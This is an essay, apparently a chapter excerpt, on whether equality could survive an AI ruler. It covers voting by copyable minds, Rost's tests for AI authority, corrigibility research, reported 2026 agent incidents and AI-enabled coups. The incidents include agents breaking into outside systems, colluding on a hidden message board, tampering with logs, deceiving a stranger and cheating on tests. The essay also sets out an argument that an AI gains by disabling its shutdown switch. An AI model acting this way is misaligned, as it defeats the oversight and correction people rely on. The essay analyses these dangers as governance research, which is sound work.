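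Contractualism would protect people from some sacrifices. If 1,000 machines each wanted a little more power to play a game, their combined wants could not outweigh one person's need for food. But a machine that needs electricity to survive may have as strong an objection as a hungry person. A contractualist might then settle on something close to equal welfare, which leaves each person in the worked example with 1.6 units.

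She would do better to object to the copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably ration permits or require parents to show they could support their children. If people could reasonably reject a right to both make unlimited babies and demand full support for them, they could reject the same right for digital minds.

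Some theories in this tradition base fair terms on what each party could get by bargaining. Shulman and Bostrom note that super-beneficiaries could not demand more than their bargaining power allowed, but they think this approach comes close to "might makes right". The approach offers little to the people in the reference case, who have no bargaining power.

A contractualist might not object to rule by the AI in itself, since the AI could work out which principles nobody could reasonably reject and apply them without asking anyone. But she would object if people could reasonably reject a principle that gives so much power to a ruler they cannot remove. Rawls's theory of justice supports this objection because his first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the right to vote, and people may not normally trade these for greater wealth.

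Relational egalitarians care from the beginning about who decides. They need not object to the machine having a welfare of 28.5 while a person has 3.16, so long as this gives the machine no power over her. They might well object to an equal division that the machine imposed, although Kolodny's restriction to natural individuals could mean that he can't call the machine her superior. Their theories offer less guidance on how to share 190 units. Anderson comes closest to sufficientarianism, because she wants everyone to have what they need to function as an equal citizen.

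Someone could therefore combine a threshold with a relational theory. Everyone would be entitled to enough, and members of society would decide together what to do with the remaining 28.2 units. Leaving that decision open would then be an advantage of the threshold.

### Votes that can be copied

Deciding together becomes difficult if some voters can copy themselves. With one vote each, the ten people have 10 of the 11 votes before the machine copies itself and 10 of 1,010 afterwards. All voters have equal power, so Dworkin's horizontal equality still holds. But the machines can now outvote the people on everything, including taxes and property, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to do so.

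Copying would also undermine the majority's power to vote out the AI in one variation on the reference case. The city and the valley have 600,900 inhabitants, so if copies could vote, the AI could stay in office by making 600,901 of them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would do if human beings could copy themselves. If a candidate for mayor made 5,000 duplicates of himself the night before an election, people would presumably change the rules, perhaps by making him share his one vote with all of them. If this would be fair to human duplicates, a similar rule could be fair to machines. The argument does not assume that humans matter more, because Shulman and Bostrom accept that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

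Making the duplicates share one vote would prevent the mayor from stealing the election, but the arrangement would become harder to defend over time. After twenty years, one duplicate might be a nurse with three children and another might be a fisherman who despised the mayor. Each would still have only a tiny fraction of a vote because of something the mayor did before they could object. Children do not share their parents' votes, and duplicates who had lived separate lives would have a good case for full votes too. It therefore seems better to limit duplication than to give duplicates a permanently smaller say.

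Another possibility is to weight representation by how much each group has at stake. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that panels of citizens decide what precautions to take for beings that might be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider a panel that represented each species according to its numbers, its degree of sentience and the probability that it is sentient. If there were a 10% chance that insects had a millionth of a human's sentience, they would have about a hundred representatives for every human representative. This may be a reasonable way to measure interests, but a large stake doesn't give insects the right to decide, just as being the sickest patient in a hospital doesn't give someone the right to run it.

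People could also refuse to give machines any votes. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* gives some support to such caution, since it lists extending political rights among the possible harms of mistaking AI systems for beings with interests like ours. But machines without votes could still persuade people who have them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* observes that discussions with peers do much to shape people's beliefs, so digital minds that people talked to regularly could give their makers considerable control over society.

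Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans and will design their successors to want this too. They recognise that it may be wrong to engineer a being's preferences to secure its consent, but they think this is easier to defend for machines than for children, because a programmer has to give a machine some preferences. Humans could then be safe and even keep their votes, but their safety would depend on what the machines wanted, since the machines could outvote them at any time.

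## Whether people could keep a more capable ruler answerable

Machines that could outvote people would be less dangerous if people could still correct them, and so would a single ruling AI. Suppose the AI holds a three-day hearing about the dam and listens to all 900 villagers. If nobody has any power over it, it can still flood the valley the next morning, whatever they said. The hearing matters much more if citizens can challenge the decision in an independent court, overturn it by a vote or remove the AI from office, because the AI then has to persuade people to get its way.

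These powers would weaken several objections to rule by an AI. Pettit objects to power that people do not control, and citizens who could contest and overrule the AI would control some of its power. Arneson's worry that a ruler might enforce a moral error forever would be much weaker if people could remove the ruler. Tocqueville's estate owner would again have a reason to talk to his neighbours about the road. The reference case excludes these powers by stipulating that nobody can remove the AI, so the question is whether people could live under a different AI that knew far more than they did and still answered to them.

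### Rost's six tests

Rost proposes six tests for any arrangement that gives authority to an AI. He applies each test first to a human institution, then to a superintelligence. He treats failing any one test as disqualifying, although he admits existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly.

| Test | What it asks | Human comparison | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its authority to the people under it? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new theory |
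| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and direct what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | The EU's early-warning system | Fails, but better design might help |
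| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

Central banks are fairly accountable. A bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its governor testifies to the legislature, and politicians can eventually appoint someone else. Legislators usually know less economics than the governor, but they can see whether inflation is above the target, and they can ask their own economists. They can still question the governor if the minutes are vague, and replace her if her answers are bad.

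The European Union shows how weak such checks can be even when everyone involved is human. National parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. If their objections reach a third of the available votes within eight weeks, the European Commission has to reconsider, but it may go ahead anyway. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support in the Council of member states' ministers.

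Rost then imagines an AI with a much smaller role than the ruler in the reference case. A constitution limits it to one field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI, and must periodically renew its authority. Even this AI fails four of the six tests.

A superintelligent ruler would fail on legitimacy because people could not follow its reasons. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. The developer withheld the program's reasoning as a trade secret, a problem that disclosure could solve. A superintelligence could disclose all its reasoning and people might still not understand it. Rost expects this, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow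 would lose the advantage that made them want it.

This seems too pessimistic about some decisions, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Engineers who could never have designed the AI's dam might still be able to test whether it will hold, but they could not test in the same way whether the villagers' grandchildren will be better off in the city.

The failure on non-domination is harder to repair. When a human institution has too much power, republicans recommend reforming it, for instance by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. But the AI's power comes from its greater ability, which would remain after any reform. People could try to judge the AI by its record, as Raz's service conception would allow. However, the AI could influence the statistics they used, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measured anything important.

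Rost claims that checks that used to be separate would begin to fail together. Suppose a court, a legislature and a newspaper each miss one bad decision in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad decision in a thousand. But if none of them understands hydrology well enough to judge the dam, and all three rely on the AI's explanation, an explanation that misleads one will probably mislead the others. All three could then miss one bad decision in ten, so together they would give hardly more protection than one of them alone.

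These results come from a conceptual analysis by one author, who directs an organisation that studies this kind of governance, not from observations of any such AI. Rost assumes in his objections that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and he does not discuss how to govern a hostile one. He considers only a single AI and leaves open whether several could check each other.

Rost argues that his tests, though drawn from democratic theory, are not rigged against a superintelligence, because human institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is fair as far as it goes, but he also defines a "radical" gap in ability as one so large that overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work. The checks therefore fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. This leaves open whether every superintelligence would be that far ahead of its overseers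 in every field, including fields where people can check its work.

### Limited mandates

A mandate limited to flood defence might not stay limited for long. Legislators might keep giving the AI new tasks because it did the old ones well. In an emergency it might exceed its powers and save so many lives that people approved afterwards. The boundary might also be unclear from the beginning, since upstream farming and the location of houses both affect floods.

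Rost suggests a different defence against each kind of growth: a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. That body would need its own hydrologists, or it would have to ask the AI whether farming was a matter of flood defence. Citizens would also have to turn down help they wanted. If the AI could prevent a third of hospital deaths, patients would die because it was kept out of hospitals, and a politician who defended the boundary would have to explain this to their families.

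Engineers can support a legal limit on an AI system by also limiting what the system is able to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends making AI systems more like tools or services and less like agents with broad responsibilities. For example, a program that can only forecast river levels is unlikely to take over a hospital. But the paper also predicts that users will want more autonomous agents as these become more capable and reliable, so the safer design may be less convenient for them.

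### Periodic renewal

Under periodic renewal, the AI's authority lapses unless people vote to continue it. The Romans were stricter with dictators, whom they appointed in emergencies for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus became dictator, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. A superintelligence might have no such reasons to step down.

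A vote on renewal also gives people a real choice only if they can manage without the AI. If the AI has run the power grid for thirty years and the last engineer who knew how to do it has retired, voting against renewal would lead to blackouts. To avoid this, the city would have to keep training engineers and let them run the grid regularly, perhaps for one week a year, even though they would run it worse than the AI does.

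### Rival systems

If one superintelligence is too clever for people to supervise, another might supervise it for them. For example, one AI could propose a dam, and a second, with different aims, could look for flaws in the proposal. Rost thinks several AIs that check one another might fix the failure on resilience and help with non-domination.

There is some evidence that AI systems can help check other AI systems. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found weaknesses nobody had known about, and the company then repaired them.

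The arrangement would fail if the rivals cooperated against the people they were meant to protect. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to be working separately. The incident shows that keeping AIs apart can be difficult, but it is only weak evidence that real rivals would collude, because these agents had similar tasks and so had more reason to cooperate than AIs with opposed aims would.

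Even if rival AIs were honest, people might have no real part in the decisions. If the two AIs disagree about the dam and nobody else can tell which is right, the villagers have to trust one of them. They would be safer than under a single AI because the two would restrain each other, but they would still be ruled by AIs. Rivalry would make the AIs answerable to people only if people could use the disagreement to reach their own decision, as a jury does after hearing two expert witnesses.

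### A human veto

The simplest remedy is to let people stop the AI. Reuters (2026) reported in July that US lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models.

Officials with this right would still have to find out in time that they needed to use it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and that OpenAI didn't discover suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July. Some decisions are also irreversible, and a veto on the dam would be little use to the villagers once the churchyard was under water. A veto also lets people reject a decision but doesn't let them choose what happens instead.

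The AI must also leave people's veto alone, and it may have a reason not to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override an AI is an obstacle to almost any goal the AI might have. Suppose an AI scores 100 points if it finishes a flood barrier and nothing if people shut it down first, which it thinks has a 30% chance of happening. If it leaves its off switch alone, it expects 70 points. If it can disable the switch but loses 5 points for doing so, it expects 95. It would prefer to disable the switch even if it neither feared death nor enjoyed power. A benevolent AI could reason in the same way, since it cannot protect a town from floods after people have shut it down.

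### Corrigibility by design

Corrigibility is meant to remove this reason for resistance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases an influential 2015 definition by the AI researcher Nate Soares and his colleagues. Under this definition, a corrigible AI shuts down when people press its shutdown button, does not stop them from pressing it, does not try to get it pressed, and makes sure that any AI it builds also obeys shutdown commands. When nobody wants to shut it down, it works normally.

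Shutdown is only part of corrigibility, which on the broader definition also requires an AI to be honest and to maintain its safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) deals only with shutdown, and drops the rule against an AI causing its own shutdown. Dropping that rule is sensible, because if the AI discovers that its own plan would destroy the town, people would presumably want it to ask them to switch it off.

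Rost considers corrigibility both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. It might accept them because it had the right values, but corrigibility was supposed to make giving an AI the right values less urgent. Its design might make it unable to escape them, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. It might also decide that keeping people's trust is the best way to govern, and people could then correct it for as long as it thought so.

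One technical approach is to make the AI indifferent to shutdown. If the AI with the flood barrier received 100 points for being shut down as well as for finishing, it would expect 100 points for leaving the switch alone and 95 for disabling it, so it would leave the switch alone. But this gives the AI no reason to tell people if the switch is broken, or to put a switch in the next AI it builds. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, such methods fail to ensure that the AI is honest or that its successors are obedient. *The Veto Variable* also describes how to build an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

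Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. The AI predicts how well each action would turn out if it could prevent people from changing its goal without giving anything up. It then chooses the action with the best prediction, ignoring how its choice might improve later predictions. Since the predictions already assume that the AI can block changes, it gains nothing by actually trying to block them. Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares) and in language models given the method in their instructions, but neither setting is much like a government.

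An AI might also welcome correction because it is unsure what people want. If it does not know how much the churchyard matters to the villagers, their objections are valuable information, and it would be foolish to silence them. *The Veto Variable* calls this the strongest reply available and accepts that its argument does not apply to an AI that has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and correctly regards people as the source of that goal. But a superintelligence might learn what the villagers want so thoroughly that their objections gave it no new information, which would weaken this reason for letting them stop it.

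*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making responsiveness to human control the AI's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. The paper also says that preventing misuse would require careful governance. This matters for equality because an AI that accepts correction must accept it from somebody. If it obeys only five people, its corrigibility gives them power over everybody else. To be answerable to citizens as equals, the AI would have to respond to a fair collective decision and refuse private orders from its engineers.

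### Whether present systems stay within their limits

No one can yet test these remedies on a superintelligence, but researchers have observed weaker systems exceeding their authority. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected the deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

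The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations outside the test. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a stranger to approve harmful code, but he refused. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

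The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so these figures do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It was also unsure how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. But nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

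Agents in ordinary use sometimes exceed their instructions too. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI estimated that in about 1 in 400 of its employees' coding tasks, its GPT-5.6 Sol model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and found 698 incidents in which systems acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. People are probably more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones, so this is not a reliable failure rate. Still, ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold in five months, while general online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold. In a later analysis, the total levelled off, but serious incidents became about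 seven times as frequent.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a fault in the test environment had connected them. When signs appeared that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models carried on. Another noticed the signs but convinced itself that they were misleading. Only the newest concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the incidents suggest that a more capable AI need not be less willing to respect limits.

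These incidents are not good evidence that a superintelligence would want to rule people, because most of the agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish a task. But an AI that cares very much about preventing floods might exceed its authority for the same reason, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a benevolent AI to respect its mandate. The incidents also ended partly because people could still outwit or overpower the agents. The stranger who refused the harmful code might have approved it if the agent had been far more persuasive than any human.

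### Whether outsiders can inspect them

People can use a veto or refuse to renew a mandate sensibly only if they know what the AI has been doing. OpenAI's record of its agents' activity was incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers estimated that only about 75–94% of the internal activity of its more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. The finding does not imply that any agent had used the flaw, but Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to tamper with logs.

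OpenAI says it has repaired all the flaws that affected safeguards in live operation, though the two groups have not verified this. It also restarted training of its most advanced models on 1 October without internet access, after an eleven-day pause. In its own tests, it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This result is useful, but it comes from the company being monitored, and the tests did not cover agents much more capable than those used. Testing before release also has limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing evaluations had missed and that emerged only when staff began using a model.

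Outside inspectors have mostly depended on companies' consent. Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw without METR announcing it, and METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had published their findings the day before.

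A government could compel a company to cooperate, although two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony. The power to compel would be much weaker against an AI that already had the final say over law and force, since it could decide what inspectors could see. Citizens who wanted to inspect such a ruler would need to secure access to its records and train people to read them before they gave it power.

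## Whether economic equality would last without human power

The citizens of the reference case have equal wealth, but they cannot make anyone keep it equal. If the AI announced that it would halve their incomes, they could not vote it out, and a strike would be pointless because machines already do the work. Many people who study politics think that equal shares last only while the people who hold them can defend them. If they are right, a society that gives an AI all its power to secure economic equality may eventually lose that equality too.

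### Why rulers have needed people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, head of the German government. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, and millions of workers went on strike. Berlin had no trams, gas or electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days. He could not govern without people to run the country, so the strikers did not have to defeat his soldiers.

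Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and owners have needed them as workers and customers. People can withhold their taxes, labor and spending, which gives them leverage even where they have no vote. Full automation would remove most of that leverage.

Mohseni (2026) works out the consequences with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Suppose people need 20% of society's resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cared nothing for them, but would produce 30% less without their help, would give them up to 30% to keep that help. If it came to lose only 10% without them, it would give them at most 10%, and they would be worse off than before AI. They could make up the difference only by threatening to destroy more than another 10% of what it could produce. As the AI became more capable, the same sabotage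 would destroy a smaller fraction of what it could produce.

These figures are the most the AI would pay. If it bargained well, it would pay only what kept people working. It would also pay very little to anyone it could replace. If ten villages can all supply the copper it needs, they have to undercut each other, so none of them has much leverage. Economic growth doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes people cheaper to support without giving an indifferent AI a reason to support them.

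### Losing influence gradually

People could lose their leverage without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice also help, but the paper suggests that this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

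One argument starts with people's role in the economy as workers and consumers. About 60% of America's national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A nurse can buy coffee because a hospital pays her, and farmers grow coffee because people like her buy it. If AI replaces her, she loses that wage. Firms that keep human managers to protect her interests would lose business to firms that don't. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, while more and more of the economy consists of machines supplying other machines. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, which makes food expensive even though entertainment is nearly free.

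Culture has depended on people too. A creed that ruined its believers would tend to die out with them. If AI systems can invent ideas and pass them to one another, harmful ideas could survive without healthy people to believe them. Human culture might flourish and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. The belief that everyone deserves an equal share is also part of culture, and people who got their news, friendship and advice from machines might stop believing it without deciding to.

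A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate its workers, and one that relies on human police has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Neither applies to a government that taxes AI profits and uses automated police. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

Taxing AI profits to give everyone an equal payment could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the burden to the state. People who used to support the government would depend on it instead, and it would no longer need their support. In the reference case, this dependence is entirely one-sided, since everyone's income comes from a ruler that needs nothing from them.

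However, much of the argument relies on competition. Firms and states give AI more authority because those that hold back fall behind, and this can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. A single benevolent AI with the final say over everything could end that competition. Kulveit and colleagues therefore explain how people might drift into the reference case better than they explain what would happen to people there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the end result, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over civilisation. The loss counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it.

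Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People also respond to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expected to become powerless might organise while a strike could still stop the trains. This is a strong objection to treating the decline as inevitable, though it supports acting early rather than waiting. *How to Count AIs* (2026) offers the weaker reassurance that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people may keep the vote, but doubt that voting will still control much.

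### A few people in command

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a different danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A few people who directed enough capable AI systems could seize a country without the cooperation of thousands of others, such as the civil servants and power-station workers Kapp needed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to stage a coup. A head of state or of an AI company might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed him personally. Developers might build in a secret loyalty, so that a system passed every test and served everyone well until its real master gave an order. Such a system might also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. The three researchers recommend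 making AI systems refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable ones among several institutions.

A coup of this kind would leave some people ruling the rest, so people would no longer be equals in Kolodny's sense. The rulers, like Soviet officials, might not keep even wealth equal for long. Gradual disempowerment differs because everyone could slowly lose influence to machines without anyone ending up above anyone else.

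Some precautions against one danger make the other worse. An AI that always obeys the people in charge of it is less likely to take power for itself but more useful to anyone planning a coup. Letting it refuse orders it considers illegitimate makes it less useful to plotters, but people then have to trust its judgement about what is legitimate. The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and would have few people to help control it, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power for itself.

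### Saving in an automated economy

Even if nobody seizes power, equal wealth may not last, because some people save more than others. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, since the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

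Their explanation is that capital has always needed labour. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When the rich accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less, while workers became more productive and their wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in developed countries at about 20–40%. Robots would remove this limit, because they could use the extra hammers and build more robots. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

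Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of public shares at over 0.9. The poorer half of Americans own about 1% of those shares. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality might settle at around 0.95. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

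The reference case begins with equal wealth, but people who save more would still become richer than others. Suppose Anna and Ben each own capital worth 100 credits, which earns 10% a year. Anna spends a fifth of her returns and Ben spends half. After fifty years she has about 4,690 credits and he has about 1,150. If their heirs have the same habits, Anna's will be almost seventeen times as rich as Ben's after a century. Today Ben's children could partly catch up by working, but in a fully automated economy they could not.

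So to keep people equally wealthy, an AI has to tax Anna continually or stop her from saving, and people have to rely on it to go on doing so. Trammell and Patel recommend high and progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances. They think countries would have to coordinate these taxes, because robot factories could move almost anywhere.

Their forecast assumes that machines can produce good substitutes for everything people make, that capital is abundant, and that owners keep what they own. Critics have challenged each part of it. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could contain inequality. In the model Bond and Kremens (2023) present in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, automating every task sends all income to capital owners only if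 a further condition holds. They favour a tax-funded basic income. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects to the unstated assumption that everyone will respect property claims indefinitely.

A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection. He expects AI systems, rather than the descendants of today's rich, to end up with the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than any human owner. Kulveit and colleagues cite the precedent of England's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If this is right, Anna's heirs would have little more security than Ben's.

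Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier in one respect, since society would no longer have to reward hard work. They also think people could keep some power after their labour became useless, because power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They suggest that a society could find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared, just as people who stopped doing physical work could keep fit by going to the gym.

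The power to destroy is a poor safeguard. The same commenter points out that a biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on computers. He adds that a state afraid of its citizens would have a reason to want fewer of them, or to control them more tightly.

### Oil states and mass armies

Some governments live mostly on oil revenue and need little tax from their people. These "rentier states", as political scientists call them, offer a partial test of whether people keep their shares when rulers stop needing them. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reports that oil-producing states are 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not generally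 make them less democratic. Oil may simply be common in places that would have had autocrats anyway.

The evidence about people's material shares is more mixed. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made average income one of the highest in Africa, yet about three-quarters of the population were below the national poverty line in 2006. Qatar also has an unelected ruler and does not need its citizens' taxes, but its citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care and well-paid government jobs. However, citizens are only a little over a tenth of residents. Migrants do most of the work and receive much less, because employers can easily replace them. This fits Mohseni's point about the ten villages and shows that being needed as a group does not help people much if each of them is dispensable.

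Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, and the country is still democratic and unusually equal. But Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before its first big oil discovery. Norwegians also still work and pay high taxes, and the fund covers only around a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can control a great deal of wealth that its citizens did not earn, but much weaker evidence about a country whose citizens are no longer needed for anything.

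By contrast, a state at war that needs millions of soldiers depends on its people more than usual. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they mobilised mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In Britain, the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and many women.

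Scheve and Stasavage explain these gains mainly by appeals to fairness, rather than by soldiers threatening not to fight. People argued that a state that conscripted poor men to fight should also conscript rich men's money. Some of the levelling had nothing to do with bargaining. The share of income going to the richest 1% in Japan fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945, largely because of wartime controls, inflation and destruction. Sweden became one of the world's most equal countries without fighting in either world war, although its workers had powerful unions and could strike.

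These cases make it likely that people do better when their rulers need them, but they do not show that people who lose their leverage always lose their share. All the cases also concern human rulers, who needed supporters. A ruler that needed nobody would be freer to neglect people but, as Rousseau's account of despots suggests, would have no supporters to reward at their expense.

### A ruler that needs no pressure

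Defenders of the AI can reply that people need leverage only against rulers who would otherwise take advantage of them. Most newborn babies are fed, even though they can't force anyone to feed them. If the AI is reliably committed to equal shares, it will tax Anna's savings and pay Ben's children whether or not anyone could force it to. An AI that needs nothing from people may also have less reason to exploit them than a king who wants their labour.

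This is a good reply, and Mohseni's model allows for it. People without any leverage can stay above their old standard of living if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare. For an AI that no longer needs people but has other goals of its own, the minimum weight is κx / (κx + b), where κ is how much the AI achieves towards its own goals with all of society's resources, x is the share of resources that people need, and b is their welfare before AI. If x is 0.2 and b is 0.63, the value in Mohseni's calculations, the AI must give people's welfare at least 24% of the weight when κ is 1, 76% when κ is 10, and 97% when κ is 100. Mohseni warns that the exact percentages depend on the units, but they rise because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants when it leaves resources for people.

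If the AI's other goals are easy to satisfy, the required weight stops rising. If its only goal is people's good, as might be true of the benevolent ruler in the reference case, it meets the condition however capable it becomes. But if its designers accidentally put even modest weight on another goal, such as proving theorems, a flaw that was harmless at first could become serious as the AI grew more capable.

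The commitment must also survive copying and competition. Suppose one version of the AI leaves people 20% of resources and a second leaves them nothing. If versions multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the second will spread unless its expected loss from penalties is at least 20% of its resources. A 30% fine with a 50% chance of detection would not be enough, because the expected loss is only 15%. This problem does not arise if a single AI rules and never makes altered copies of itself, but it probably does if different countries have different AIs.

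A law guaranteeing equal shares needs somebody to enforce it, and if the enforcer is another AI, the shares depend on that AI's commitment instead. Such promises can be conditional under human law too. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built up with oil money. In 2016 the governor halved it, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could respond at the polls, and two years later they elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount. In the reference case, they could only have hoped that the AI would reverse the cut.

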